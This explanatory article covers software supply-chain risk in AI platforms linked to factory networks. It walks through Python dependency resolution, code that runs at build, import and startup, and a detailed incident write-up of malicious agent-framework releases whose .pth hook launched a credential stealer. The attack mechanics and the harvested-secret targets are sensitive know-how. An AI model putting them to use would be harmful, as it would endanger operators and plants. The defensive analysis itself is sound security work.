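# Software supply-chain risk in AI platforms connected to industrial networks

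## What an AI platform is made of and how it connects to a plant

Software supply-chain risk is the risk an organisation takes on when it installs outside software, which may contain flaws that its developers or their suppliers introduced, deliberately or by mistake. An AI platform, the server-side software around a language model, carries a good deal of this risk because developers build most of it from publicly available components.

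A break-in can do more harm when the platform is also connected to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, gives industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples. A break-in on an office network leads to lost data and money, but one on an OT network can also stop production or hurt people.

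### A maintenance assistant

A factory's engineers might use a maintenance assistant that answers questions using the equipment manuals and the plant's historian, a database of time-stamped sensor readings. If an engineer asks why the bearing temperature on pump 12 has been climbing since Monday, the assistant replies with the readings, the manual's list of likely causes and a suggestion about what to check first.

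Companies are building systems like the one in this invented factory. In the conference abstract *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries*, AVEVA, which sells the PI historian, describes how the Japanese manufacturer gave language models access to its PI data so that staff who monitor its gas turbines around the world can ask about them in ordinary language. In *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure*, Afshari (2026) presented AVEVA's own packaged version of such a system. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists answering questions from manuals and past work orders among a maintenance agent's usual jobs.

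In the example, the assistant only advises, and a person decides what to do about the pump. According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), this matches current practice in control rooms, where language models work best for now as backup assistants and do not run the plant. Because the assistant isn't designed to control equipment, an attacker who wants to affect equipment through it has to use the server's network connections and stored credentials.

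### One question, from keyboard to answer

Before the assistant can answer questions, the factory's developer builds it with an orchestration framework, a library or service that chains model calls, tools and stored data into an application. Well-known examples are LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow. According to LangChain's documentation, a loader then reads the manuals and a splitter cuts them into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A vector database, such as Chroma or Milvus, stores the lists and searches them.

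The embedding model makes the server depend on one more outside supplier, which the developer may not remember choosing. According to Chroma's *Embedding Functions*, the database by default runs a small model on the local machine and automatically downloads the model's files if they are missing. The developer can instead send the text to an outside provider.

When the engineer asks about pump 12, the following happens:

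1. The orchestration framework receives the question and sends it to the model gateway, together with a description of two tools: a search of the manuals and a query to the historian.
2. The gateway, software such as LiteLLM that routes requests to many model providers, forwards the question to a language model. The model's reply is a request to use both tools, with the pump number and the dates filled in.
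3. The framework runs the manual search. The embedding model converts the search text to numbers, and the vector database returns the passages whose numbers lie closest.
4. A connector, the piece of software that links the platform to plant data, fetches the temperature readings from the historian.
5. The framework sends the question, the passages and the readings back through the gateway. The model writes an answer, and the framework shows it to the engineer.

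LangChain calls this arrangement agentic retrieval because the model decides when to search. In a simpler two-step design, the framework always searches first and then calls the model. Both designs use much the same components.

### What each part holds

Each of these parts has to prove to some other part that it may make a request, so the platform accumulates credentials.

The gateway holds the most secrets. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes a master key, which belongs to the administrator and can create other keys, and "virtual" keys, which applications use in place of the providers' real keys. The gateway also needs a login to its database and the access keys that model providers issue and use for billing. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* adds that the database contains all the virtual keys, user and team records, model configurations and a log of every request. Control Plane, a hosting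 company that offers a ready-made LiteLLM installation, lists one more secret, a "salt key" that encrypts any provider keys stored in that database.

A company can keep provider keys out of the LiteLLM gateway's configuration files by storing them in an outside secret manager, such as HashiCorp Vault. This helps less against an attacker whose code is already running inside the gateway, because the gateway needs the keys in usable form to call the providers. Attackers have already compromised releases of LiteLLM.

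The orchestration framework needs a virtual key for the gateway, a login for the vector database and any credentials the connector requires. It holds fewer secrets than the gateway, but it can reach every other part of the platform.

The vector database requires a login only if someone has turned authentication on. According to Milvus' *Authenticate User Access*, administrators of that database must enable authentication in a setting, and every new installation has a root user whose default password is printed in the documentation. This may be too little protection for what the database holds. Manuals are not very sensitive, but a company that also loads network diagrams, asset inventories or logic diagrams has collected in one place engineering data that adversaries value highly, according to government guidance on AI in OT.

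The connector holds the credential that matters most to the plant. AVEVA offers access to its PI historian over OPC UA, an open standard for exchanging industrial data. The interface accepts a digital certificate as proof of identity and leaves anonymous access off by default, so in the example the AI server stores a certificate for the historian. The interface lets a client read data, subscribe to updates and write data. The assistant only needs to read, so whoever sets up the connection has to limit it to that. A false value in the historian can mislead the people and programs that rely on the record, though it does not by itself turn a valve.

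Other connectors let an AI assistant change equipment settings, which the factory's assistant has no tool to do. ETM professional control's *WinCC OA MCP Server* links AI assistants to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and control equipment. One of its sample requests is to set a pump to 50%. The documentation warns that changes directly affect the connected industrial process and advises users who want read-only access to leave out the tools that write to the system, but its minimal configuration for new users includes one. A single access token protects the connection.

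### Packages and where they come from

Most of the software in the example reaches the server as Python packages. A package is a versioned archive file that a computer downloads and installs, and a release is one numbered version of a project. A requirement is a line in which the developer states that the assistant needs a certain package, for example at "version 1.3 or later". An installer program then finds a release that satisfies it.

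The package installer normally looks on PyPI, the Python Package Index. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* defines PyPI as the Python community's default index, open to all Python developers to download packages and distribute their own. This openness lets the developer assemble an assistant without writing much of it, but it also lets anyone publish there. Maria (2026), in *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, put the number of projects at over 700,000. PyPI (2025), in its annual review, counted more than 3.9 million new files, or over 10,000 a day, far more than any staff could read.

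Packages also depend on other packages. If the developer asks for LangChain, the installer also fetches everything LangChain requires, then everything those packages require. A package installed only because another package requires it is called a transitive dependency. The developer may never have heard of it, but once the assistant loads it, its code normally runs with the same permissions as the rest of the program.

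### Malicious releases and unpatched flaws

An attacker wants remote code execution (RCE) on the factory's server, which is the ability to run code of their choosing on a machine from elsewhere on a network. Code that runs inside the gateway or the framework can use that program's credentials.

Outside components can lead to this through a malicious release or an unpatched flaw. In a malicious release, somebody deliberately puts hostile code into a package, either in a new project or by taking over one that people already trust, and the server downloads it like any other update. With an unpatched flaw, the package's developers have made an honest mistake, such as letting the program treat incoming data as instructions, and an attacker who knows of the mistake sends the server something that triggers it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) counts both as supply-chain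 risks, listing the insertion of malicious software alongside poor development practices.

Publicly known flaws usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a reference number that vendors, researchers and customers can use to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Many also have a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The published score normally describes the flaw in general, so the factory has to adjust it for whether the affected server is a test machine or one connected to a historian.

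Malicious releases and unpatched flaws call for different defences, mainly because time works in opposite directions. A malicious release is most dangerous when it is new and nobody has noticed it. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. Its staff dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. A factory that installs nothing younger than a week would therefore avoid a lot of malware at almost no cost. (The clock in those figures seems to start when someone makes a report, so a week's wait does not help against hostile code that goes unnoticed for a month.)

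An unpatched flaw becomes riskier with time. The vulnerable version is already on the server, and once the developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. The factory's operators therefore want to install that update quickly.

A firewall that blocks incoming connections will not stop a malicious release, because the server itself requests the download. To exploit a flaw, however, an attacker usually has to get a request or a file to the vulnerable program, so restricting who can reach that program helps a lot. A tool that compares installed versions with a list of CVEs should find the known flaws, but it will miss a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

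A factory cannot fully follow both policies. Always installing the latest version exposes it to malicious releases, while waiting a week delays urgent fixes. An exception for security updates seems unavoidable, and somebody then has to judge which updates qualify.

### Where the assistant sits in the plant's network

How much this matters to the pump depends on where the server is. Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the physical equipment up to the business offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* maps uses of AI onto these levels. Nine government agencies from seven countries published this guidance in December 2025, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC).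 The table condenses their mapping.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Predictive models that give early warning of equipment faults |
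| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT systems | Language models and AI agents, analysis of plant data together with business data |

Predictive models, which learn from sensor data to forecast a number or flag a fault, are mostly used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

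An industrial DMZ, a buffer network, should sit between the business levels and the plant. In the architectures that NIST recommends, all traffic between the business network and the plant's operations network goes through services inside the DMZ. Firewalls allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so a machine at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at levels 2, 1 or 0.

In this scheme, the maintenance assistant's server belongs at level 4, with the business systems, and the historian is at level 3, so every question about pump 12 needs data from across the boundary. The connector can either keep a standing connection through the DMZ and query the historian directly, or read copies of the readings that the plant sends out to a database on the business side. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage sending copies out because it gives the AI system no lasting access to the plant network.

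The example factory has the standing connection. An attacker who gets code running on its AI server starts on the business network, with a certificate for a level 3 system and an approved path to it. No approved path leads from there to the pump's controller at level 1. To reach the controller, the attacker would have to take over the historian or a system near it and work down from there, and each step would require another flaw, another credential or a misconfigured firewall.

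The recommended layout provides that distance, but some installations will not have it, and the agencies qualify their description with "typically". The WinCC OA connector, for example, runs inside the SCADA project, at level 2. When its writing tools are switched on, it gives an AI assistant an approved way to change the equipment's settings. An attacker on the assistant's machine would need only the access token to do the same, and the token is in a configuration file on that machine.

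## How a few chosen packages become hundreds

The developer of the factory's assistant may name only four packages: the orchestration framework, the vector database, the model gateway and the connector to the historian. Everything else the installer fetches is a transitive dependency.

### How the installer chooses versions

Every release of a Python package lists the other packages it requires, usually with limits on which versions are acceptable. ">=1.3" means version 1.3 or anything later, "==1.3" means only that version, and "~=3.1.2" means 3.1.2 or a later release in the 3.1 series. Developers often set both a lower and an upper limit. For example, ecosyste.ms' *ragstack-ai-langflow*, a catalogue entry for an older build of Langflow, lists a requirement for the Chroma database at version 0.4 or later but below 0.5.

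Some requirements are optional. A publisher can group them under a name, known as an extra, and users who want the group add that name in square brackets when they install the package. The Langflow build requires sentence-transformers, a library that runs embedding models, only for users who ask for the extra "local". One package can also require another's extras. The same build requires "crewai[tools]", so everyone who installs it also gets the optional tools of CrewAI, a framework for AI agents.

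A metapackage has little or no code of its own and exists to install a set of other packages. The package "jupyter", for example, installs the parts of a popular notebook program. The developer adds one line to a file, and that line can install dozens of packages.

Python's standard installer, pip, works out the full set by trial and error. pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains the process with an imaginary package called "tea":

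1. pip picks the most recent version of tea and reads its requirements, which include a spoon and a cup.
2. It picks the most recent spoon and the most recent cup that the requirements allow, and reads their requirements in turn.
3. If that cup is incompatible with that spoon, pip goes back and tries an older cup, then a still older one, until the two fit. This is called backtracking.
4. pip continues until every requirement has a matching package. If no combination works, it stops with an error.

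Because the resolver prefers recent versions, it will normally select a release published an hour ago if it fits the range, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Backtracking can instead make it choose an older version. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, so a single strict requirement deep in the dependency tree can keep the whole application on an old version that lacks a security fix.

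### Why the same command installs different code

The developer might install the assistant on a test server on Monday, then use the same command to install it on the production server on Thursday. If any package in the tree has a suitable new release in between, the production server gets code that nobody at the factory has tested.

This is likely, because AI packages change quickly. *Python AI Dependency Security Index 2026* (Francis, 2026) recorded the current versions of 21 packages common in AI systems on 2 August 2026. Twenty were at most 90 days old. Going by the listed release dates, nine were less than a week old, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the web framework FastAPI. The index comes from a company that sells dependency audits, but anyone can check the release dates on PyPI.

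Installing on a server that already has some of the packages gives a third result. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) points out that pip leaves an installed dependency alone as long as its version still meets the requirements. The factory's old server can therefore keep a vulnerable version even when the same command installs the repaired one on new servers. A lock file removes these differences by specifying the exact version of every package.

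### How large the trees are

The best published dependency count for a real AI framework is from September 2024. Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024) describes a chatbot that, much like the factory's assistant, answers questions from a company's own documents. Microsoft's engineers installed four LangChain packages and counted the lines in each one's dependency tree: 24 for the core package, 59 for the OpenAI connector, 90 for the main package and 155 for the community integrations.

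These figures overstate the number of separate packages, because a package that appears in several branches is counted once for each. Adding the four figures together would overstate it further, since the other three packages all depend on the core. LangChain has also gone from version 0.2 to 1.3 since then, so a count made today would differ.

Langflow has more direct dependencies. According to PyPI Stats' *langflow*, version 1.7.1 directly requires more than 40 packages, not counting the packages those require in turn. They include Chroma, connectors to services from Google, IBM and Atlassian, and a library that reads text in images. The factory's assistant would use very few of these packages, but installing Langflow would put all of them on its server.

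Ordinary Python packages usually have far fewer dependencies than AI platforms. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular packages in each of ten programming ecosystems. The Python packages averaged 4.2 direct dependencies and 10.2 in total, while Java packages from the Maven repository averaged 80.3 in total. These numbers suggest that very large dependency trees are not a general problem in Python, and that an AI platform's dependencies come largely from frameworks designed to connect to a wide range of other software.

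Mahon and colleagues got a very different average. They had pip work out the dependencies of every package on PyPI and succeeded for 378,573 of them. The mean was 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies. This count includes repeats, like Microsoft's, and a few enormous trees pull the mean up, while most packages have fewer than two direct dependencies. (The deepest tree, at 23 levels, appears to belong to somebody who was using version requirements to encode the rules of Sudoku.)

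A few hundred packages is a reasonable guess for a whole platform with a framework, a gateway and a database, but none of these studies counted the packages in such a platform. Factory staff can check their own server with the command "pip list", which prints every Python package in the server's environment.

### What the package list leaves out

That list is still incomplete. Python programs often rely on libraries written in compiled languages such as C, and publishers copy these into the wheel, the ready-to-install form of a Python release. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security work, calls such copies phantom dependencies. According to PEP 770, a Python design document on packaging, the wheel for the image library Pillow contains 16 compiled libraries, and the widely used scanners Syft and Grype detect none of them.

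Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages bundle outside libraries, but these packages affect 28% of PyPI through transitive dependencies. When a factory's administrators update the operating system's copy of a library, the copy bundled in a wheel doesn't change until the package's publisher builds a new wheel and the factory installs it.

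Publishers do not always rebuild their packages promptly when a bundled library is fixed. The researchers checked for one known flaw in each of ten commonly bundled libraries. They found 39 packages whose latest release contained a vulnerable copy and could call the vulnerable function. One was pymssql, which connects Python programs to Microsoft SQL Server databases and has more than 35 million downloads a month. A maintainer told them that "wheels need to be recreated more regularly", even if the Python code has not changed.

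Scanners can also report flaws that have already been fixed. Linux distributions often repair an old version of a library without changing its main version number, so a scanner that looks only at that number misses the repair. On a test set of 217 bundled libraries, at most 33% of the flaws reported by four existing tools were real. The researchers' own tool, which identifies exactly which distribution package a copy came from, raised no false alarms on that set.

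Containers add more software, because each one bundles a program with the operating-system files it needs. Developers usually start from a base image that somebody else has published, and pip does not list the operating-system software in that image. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a study by Soto-Valero and colleagues that found unneeded operating-system and Python packages in containers for machine-learning systems.

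Some components arrive only after installation, such as the embedding model that Chroma downloads when its files are missing. Connectors that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI assistants to tools) can also arrive this way, because users often start them with a command that downloads the code on the spot. Snyk, which sells security software, scanned the machines of nearly 10,000 developers and found that 50.8% had live MCP connections. The developers also had an average of 18 "skills", which are add-on instructions and scripts for AI agents. These were developers' own machines, not production servers, so the figures show how common these tools are among developers but are little evidence of what plants use.

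### The chance of at least one malicious release

A long list matters even if each package on it is very unlikely to turn hostile. Let *p* be the chance that a given package delivers a malicious release to the server within a year, and *n* the number of packages. The chance that one package stays clean is 1 − *p*. If the packages are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one malicious release is

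1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 300 packages and *p* = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, this comes to about 14%. The value of *p* is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed yearly chance per package | 30 packages | 300 packages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 0.0005 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.005 | 14% | 78% |

Dividing PyPI's 2,000 or so malware reports in 2025 by its 700,000 projects gives about 0.003, but this is an unreliable estimate of *p*. Some of those reports concern projects that attackers created to spread malware, which no established package would require. A malicious release also reaches the factory only if the server installs something while that release is available, so a server that updates twice a year has a lower *p* than one that fetches the newest versions every night. The table is therefore more useful for comparing choices than for prediction.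 For example, halving the number of packages roughly halves the risk, as long as the result is small.

The formula also treats the packages as independent, which they are not. One person or team may publish several of them, so one stolen account can lead to several malicious releases. A compromised build tool can do the same if many projects use it for their releases.

Suppose that 60 accounts publish the factory's 300 packages, five each, and that an attacker who takes over an account poisons all five. If each account has a 0.0005 chance of being taken over in a year, each package's *p* is unchanged. The chance of at least one malicious release that year falls from 14% to about 3%, because there are now only 60 separate chances of a takeover. But the server may get five malicious packages from one takeover. The expected number of malicious releases per year is 0.15 in both cases.

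If *p* stays the same, shared control makes bad years rarer but worse. However, *p* may rise, because an account or tool that controls many packages is a more attractive target, and attackers may put more work into compromising it.

The dependencies themselves are similarly concentrated. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models on PyPI and npm, its JavaScript equivalent. The five most connected packages had an average of 1,207 direct dependents each, and flaws in transformers, a library for running models, could affect more than 1,300 other packages. A single flaw can therefore affect unrelated companies at the same time. Some other frameworks install LiteLLM as a dependency, so it can reach a server without anyone there having chosen it.

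### Known flaws in the tree

Unpatched flaws are much more common than malicious releases. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models. Of the 33 projects with a dependency file, 25 accepted at least one package version with a known flaw. Vulnerable versions appeared in 19.8% of the requirements that fixed an exact version and 28.5% of those that gave a range.

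Liu and colleagues conclude that loose version ranges increase the risk, but exact requirements for a vulnerable version may be more worrying. An exact requirement makes pip install that version, whereas a range only permits it, and on a new server pip would normally install a later release. Mahon and colleagues counted both cases across PyPI, using a list of 67 known flaws. They found that 4,655 packages (about 1%) required a vulnerable version and another 141,044 (37%) only permitted one. A longer list of flaws would raise both numbers.

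The flaws also tend to be deep in the tree. Where a package required a vulnerable version, the path to it was 4.1 levels long on average, while the average tree in the study was 2.3 levels deep. A developer who checks only the packages on their own list would miss most of these flaws.

Waiting for a fix usually works, but not always. Of the 890 flaws that Liu and colleagues collected, 68.9% had a fix before they became public and 28% got one afterwards, typically within 25 days. The remaining 3.1% never got one. These were mostly in less popular projects, which probably include most abandoned packages. Half of the flaws had been in the code for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them, so a clean scan today is weak evidence that nobody will find a flaw next year.

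These results describe code that researchers and companies released alongside their models, and a production platform may be better maintained. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the flaws, and the factory's assistant might use none of them. A scan of a large dependency tree can also find no known vulnerabilities, as it did when Microsoft's engineers checked their four LangChain packages in 2024.

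### Flaws that the application never reaches

Many of the flaws in a deep dependency tree may not matter, because they are in code that the application never calls. The assistant might use only one of a library's hundreds of functions. If the flaw is in a function that never runs, an attacker normally has no way to trigger it.

Good evidence suggests that this share is large. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) cites an audit by Zhou and colleagues that found a 92% false-positive rate for scanning based on component lists. Checking whether the application used the vulnerable functions removed 62% of those false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues got a similar figure for bundled libraries. Of the 3,831 packages they found that required a vulnerable version of another package, only 312 (8%) had a chain of calls leading to the vulnerable function.

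But that 8% is low mainly because of one package, Pillow, which accounts for 3,424 of the 3,831 cases. Only 104 of those reach the flaw. Without Pillow, 208 of 407 do, or about half. The share also varies widely among the other packages. It is 44 of 56 for pycurl, which transfers data over networks, but 2 of 70 for igraph, which analyses graphs. An average like "92% of alerts are noise" is therefore not a good reason for the factory to ignore a particular alert.

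Working out which code can run is also hard in Python. Analysis tools read the source and draw a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Python programs often pass functions and classes around as values and call them later, so these tools may not be able to identify what will be called. Researchers ran 39 projects and found that the tool PyCG had identified only 49% of the calls that took place. Alexopoulos and colleagues used PyCG for the Python part of their analysis, so some of the packages they counted as safe may not be.

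Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested such verdicts on two command-line programs. They used a different tool, Joern, to mark the functions that supposedly could never run, and then ran the programs to check. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 marked functions ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of 24 did. All five security warnings that the analysis had dismissed were in functions that ran.

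A few calls missing from the call graph caused many of the errors. In asciinema, adding four missing calls made 50 of the 113 functions reachable, because each missing call had cut off everything below it. The researchers deliberately studied programs on which Joern and a hand-made call graph disagreed, so the error rate for Python programs in general is probably lower. Even so, a "reachable" result seems safer to act on than an "unreachable" one. The factory could use these tools to decide which flaws to fix first, but it shouldn't use them to close an alert permanently, especially on a server with a path to the historian.

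None of this lowers the 14% from the earlier calculation. A flaw takes effect only when the application calls the faulty function, but the author of a malicious release can make its code run during installation or whenever Python starts.

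## How installing a Python package can run hostile code

Hostile code in a package takes effect only when a program on the server runs it. That can happen when the installer builds the package, when a program imports it, or whenever Python starts. The code runs with the permissions of the program that triggered it, so the damage depends partly on which user account was running that program.

### While pip builds a package

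Publishers can release a package as a ready-to-install wheel or as a source distribution, which pip has to build on the installing machine. Many publish both, in which case pip uses a wheel if one fits the server's operating system and Python version, and otherwise builds the source distribution.

Building a package means running code that comes with it. Older packages usually include a script called setup.py, and newer ones name a build tool, which can run the author's own scripts. In a legitimate package, this code might compile a library written in C. But nothing restricts it to that job, so a hostile script can read files and send them elsewhere.

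pip may need to run this code just to find out what a source distribution requires. When it backtracks, it can run code from an older release that it then rejects. That release would never appear in the output of "pip list".

Build code runs with the permissions of whoever started pip. On the factory's server, pip should run under a limited account, but administrators sometimes install packages with full rights, and container builds commonly run as root, the administrator account on Linux. The developer would see pip's routine message that it is building the package, but pip hides the build script's output unless the build fails or the developer asks to see it.

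### When a program imports a package

The import instruction loads a package into a running Python program. Python first runs the package's initialisation file, so hostile code in that file runs before the program calls any of the package's functions. This can happen even if the developer never imports the package directly, because an orchestration framework imports many of its own dependencies when the assistant loads it.

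Attackers put hostile code in mistralai, the Python package of the AI company Mistral. Tom's Hardware reports that the code, in version 2.4.6, ran on import and downloaded a second program. That program mainly stole credentials, but it could also try to delete every file on the machine, depending on where the machine appeared to be located.

Code that runs on import has the permissions of the importing program. In the factory, that program is the assistant, which can use the historian's certificate. The engineers would probably not notice as long as the rest of the package worked. The server would make an unexpected outgoing connection, but nobody would see it unless someone was recording and checking such connections.

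### Whenever Python starts

A startup hook is a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if no one uses the package that supplied it. At startup, Python normally loads a standard module called "site", which reads every .pth file in the folder where pip puts installed packages. These files exist mainly to list extra folders where Python should look for modules, but Python runs any line that begins with "import" as code.

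The site module also tries to import a module called sitecustomize. Administrators can write a sitecustomize.py file to change settings for every Python program in an environment, and a hostile package can supply one too. Python loads only the first sitecustomize it finds, so a hostile copy may clash with an existing one. An environment can hold any number of .pth files, which may make them more convenient for attackers.

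A startup hook runs with the permissions of whoever starts Python in that environment. If an administrator runs a maintenance script there, the hook has administrator rights for that run, even if the assistant uses a limited account. The user sees nothing unusual if the hook runs in the background. Turning off the site module is impractical for most programs because Python also uses it to find installed packages.

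Installing from wheels avoids running build code, but Python can still run hostile code from a .pth file. pip copies the file into place with the rest of the package, and the hook in it runs the next time Python starts.

### Lookalike and invented names

An attacker still has to get the hostile package onto the server. One way is typosquatting, which means publishing a project whose name resembles a popular one, perhaps with two letters swapped or a hyphen added, and waiting for developers to mistype.

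Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that do not exist but have plausible names. An attacker who finds a name that models generate repeatedly can register it on PyPI, and the next developer who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking that the package exists no longer protects the developer.

Both tricks depend on someone asking for the wrong package. In the case of agent-framework, developers asked for the right one.

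### The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, the metapackage that installs Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft Agent Framework is an orchestration framework, like LangChain. The metapackage gets about 192,000 downloads a month, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) by SafeDep, a company that scans new packages. The table combines SafeDep's timeline with the times PyPI blocked each release, which come from *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026).

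| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker uploads version 1.26.1 |
| 20:57 | SafeDep flags it as malicious, after 22 minutes |
| 21:06 | PyPI blocks it |
| 21:08 | The attacker uploads version 1.26.2 |
| 21:12 | SafeDep flags it, after 4 minutes |
| 21:16 | PyPI blocks it |

The 22-minute figure applies to one company's scanner. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company detected both releases within three minutes. But a security company's warning does not stop other people from downloading a package, and PyPI kept offering version 1.26.1 for nine minutes after SafeDep flagged it. The two releases were available for about 39 minutes in total.

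*Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline* (Tadros, 2026) reports that automatic update tools such as Renovate began proposing the malicious versions to developers within six minutes. In many projects, such a proposal starts an automatic test run, which installs the new version before anyone has looked at it.

The second upload came two minutes after PyPI blocked the first. PyPI had removed a file, but the attacker could still publish.

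A careful observer could have spotted differences between the malicious releases and genuine ones. Every release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 included both a wheel and a source distribution, but the malicious releases had only a wheel. The file had also grown from 6,681 bytes to 10,402. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis from the security company Wiz, adds that Microsoft's public source code had no matching release and did not contain the hostile code. Customers could not tell the releases apart cryptographically, because even the genuine version 1.26.0 had no attestation, a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced a release.

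In version 1.26.1 the startup hook was a 28-byte .pth file with one line, which imported the metapackage. A few lines that the attacker had added to the metapackage's initialisation file then started a credential-stealing program as a separate background process. The original Python program continued at once, so a test run or a build took no longer than usual. The stealer suppressed its error messages, and its files had names that suggested routine diagnostics. The releases also installed the genuine framework, so applications kept working.

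Version 1.26.2 restored the clean initialisation file and moved the stealer to new files, along with a new .pth file. An administrator who searched only for the first version's file names would have missed it.

The hook also complicated the search for affected machines, because pip is itself a Python program and using it to inspect the suspect package starts the stealer again. Cornelißen passes on advice not to start Python on a suspect system and to look for the files with other tools. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*, the security company JFrog found that uninstalling the package also triggers the hook. Deleting the .pth file prevents later runs but does not stop a copy of the stealer that is already running.

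### What the stealer collected

The stealer first searched environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to a program. Developers often put secrets in them. The stealer took any variable whose name contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD or KEY, or the name of a service such as Azure, GitHub or OpenAI. It also tried to read the variables of up to 300 other running processes.

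Linux normally lets a program read the environment variables of other processes that run under the same account. If the framework and the model gateway share an account on the factory's server, a hook in the framework's environment could use the second step to take the gateway's master key and the model providers' keys, even if the gateway's own packages were clean.

The stealer then copied up to 60 credential files, or 80 in the second version. They included logins for Azure's command-line tool, Git, Docker and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, along with settings files in folders where developers commonly put applications. None of the targets that Read lists is specific to industrial software. The stealer would have copied a historian password in one of those settings files, but it might have missed a certificate stored elsewhere.

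The stealer collected stored secrets and also requested new ones. Azure can give a machine a "managed identity", which lets programs on it get temporary access tokens without a stored password. Any code running on the machine can usually request these tokens, so a company that had removed every password from its server would still have been exposed. The stealer requested tokens for 12 services, including file storage, the vault where companies keep secrets, and the interface for managing Azure itself.

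The stealer made similar requests on build servers, which automatically test and package software. Companies can set up Azure to trust a particular build job, so that the job can exchange proof of its identity for access. Version 1.26.1 tried to get this proof from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and version 1.26.2 also tried GitHub Actions. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that the stealer ran with whatever access the build job had.

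Some of these attempts probably failed. KBY Technologies reports that JFrog found the request to Azure DevOps was malformed and would not have worked. The security company StepSecurity had not confirmed that any service issued a token. But the access token that some build jobs keep in an environment variable would still have leaked.

### Why going back to version 1.26.0 was not enough

After the attack, Aikido and others told developers to pin agent-framework to version 1.26.0, meaning to require exactly that release. This kept out the two malicious versions, but it did not pin every package that the metapackage installs.

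SafeDep noticed that PyPI listed two maintainers for agent-framework, Microsoft's own account and one called "vibiret", created on the day of the attack. The new account could also publish to five related projects. Installing agent-framework also installs four of them: its connectors for OpenAI, Purview and Redis, and a package of tools.

Version 1.26.0 of agent-framework requires exactly version 1.26.0 of the core package, with an extra called "all". That extra accepts any release below version 2.0 of the four packages. Because pip normally installs the newest release allowed, a fresh installation of the "safe" version would have picked up a new malicious release of any of the four. On 18 November the account still had access to all six projects.

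There is no sign that the attacker used this opportunity. None of the five related projects had published anything since 12 November, before the account existed, and the account could not publish the core package. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), Microsoft maintains that the attack affected only the metapackage. Still, developers who followed the advice were relying on the attacker not to try again. A lock file from before the attack would have protected them better because it also fixes the versions of the four packages.

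### The cause and the number of victims

The new account is the obvious suspect for the uploads, but the evidence is circumstantial. PyPI does not show the public who uploaded a file, and when SafeDep wrote, neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released a log that would identify the uploader. It was also unclear how the account became a maintainer. An intruder with a Microsoft employee's login could have added it, for example. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that someone had got into an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but nobody else has confirmed this.

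Microsoft made the framework's source repository private within about a day of the attack. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, apologised for the disruption on 25 November and called the closure a necessary precaution. In the same statement, Microsoft confirmed that someone had uploaded both versions without authorisation and that both stole credentials, but gave no date for reopening the repository. According to Le Monde Informatique, Microsoft also advises affected companies to rebuild their environments and replace any credentials the stealer could have reached.

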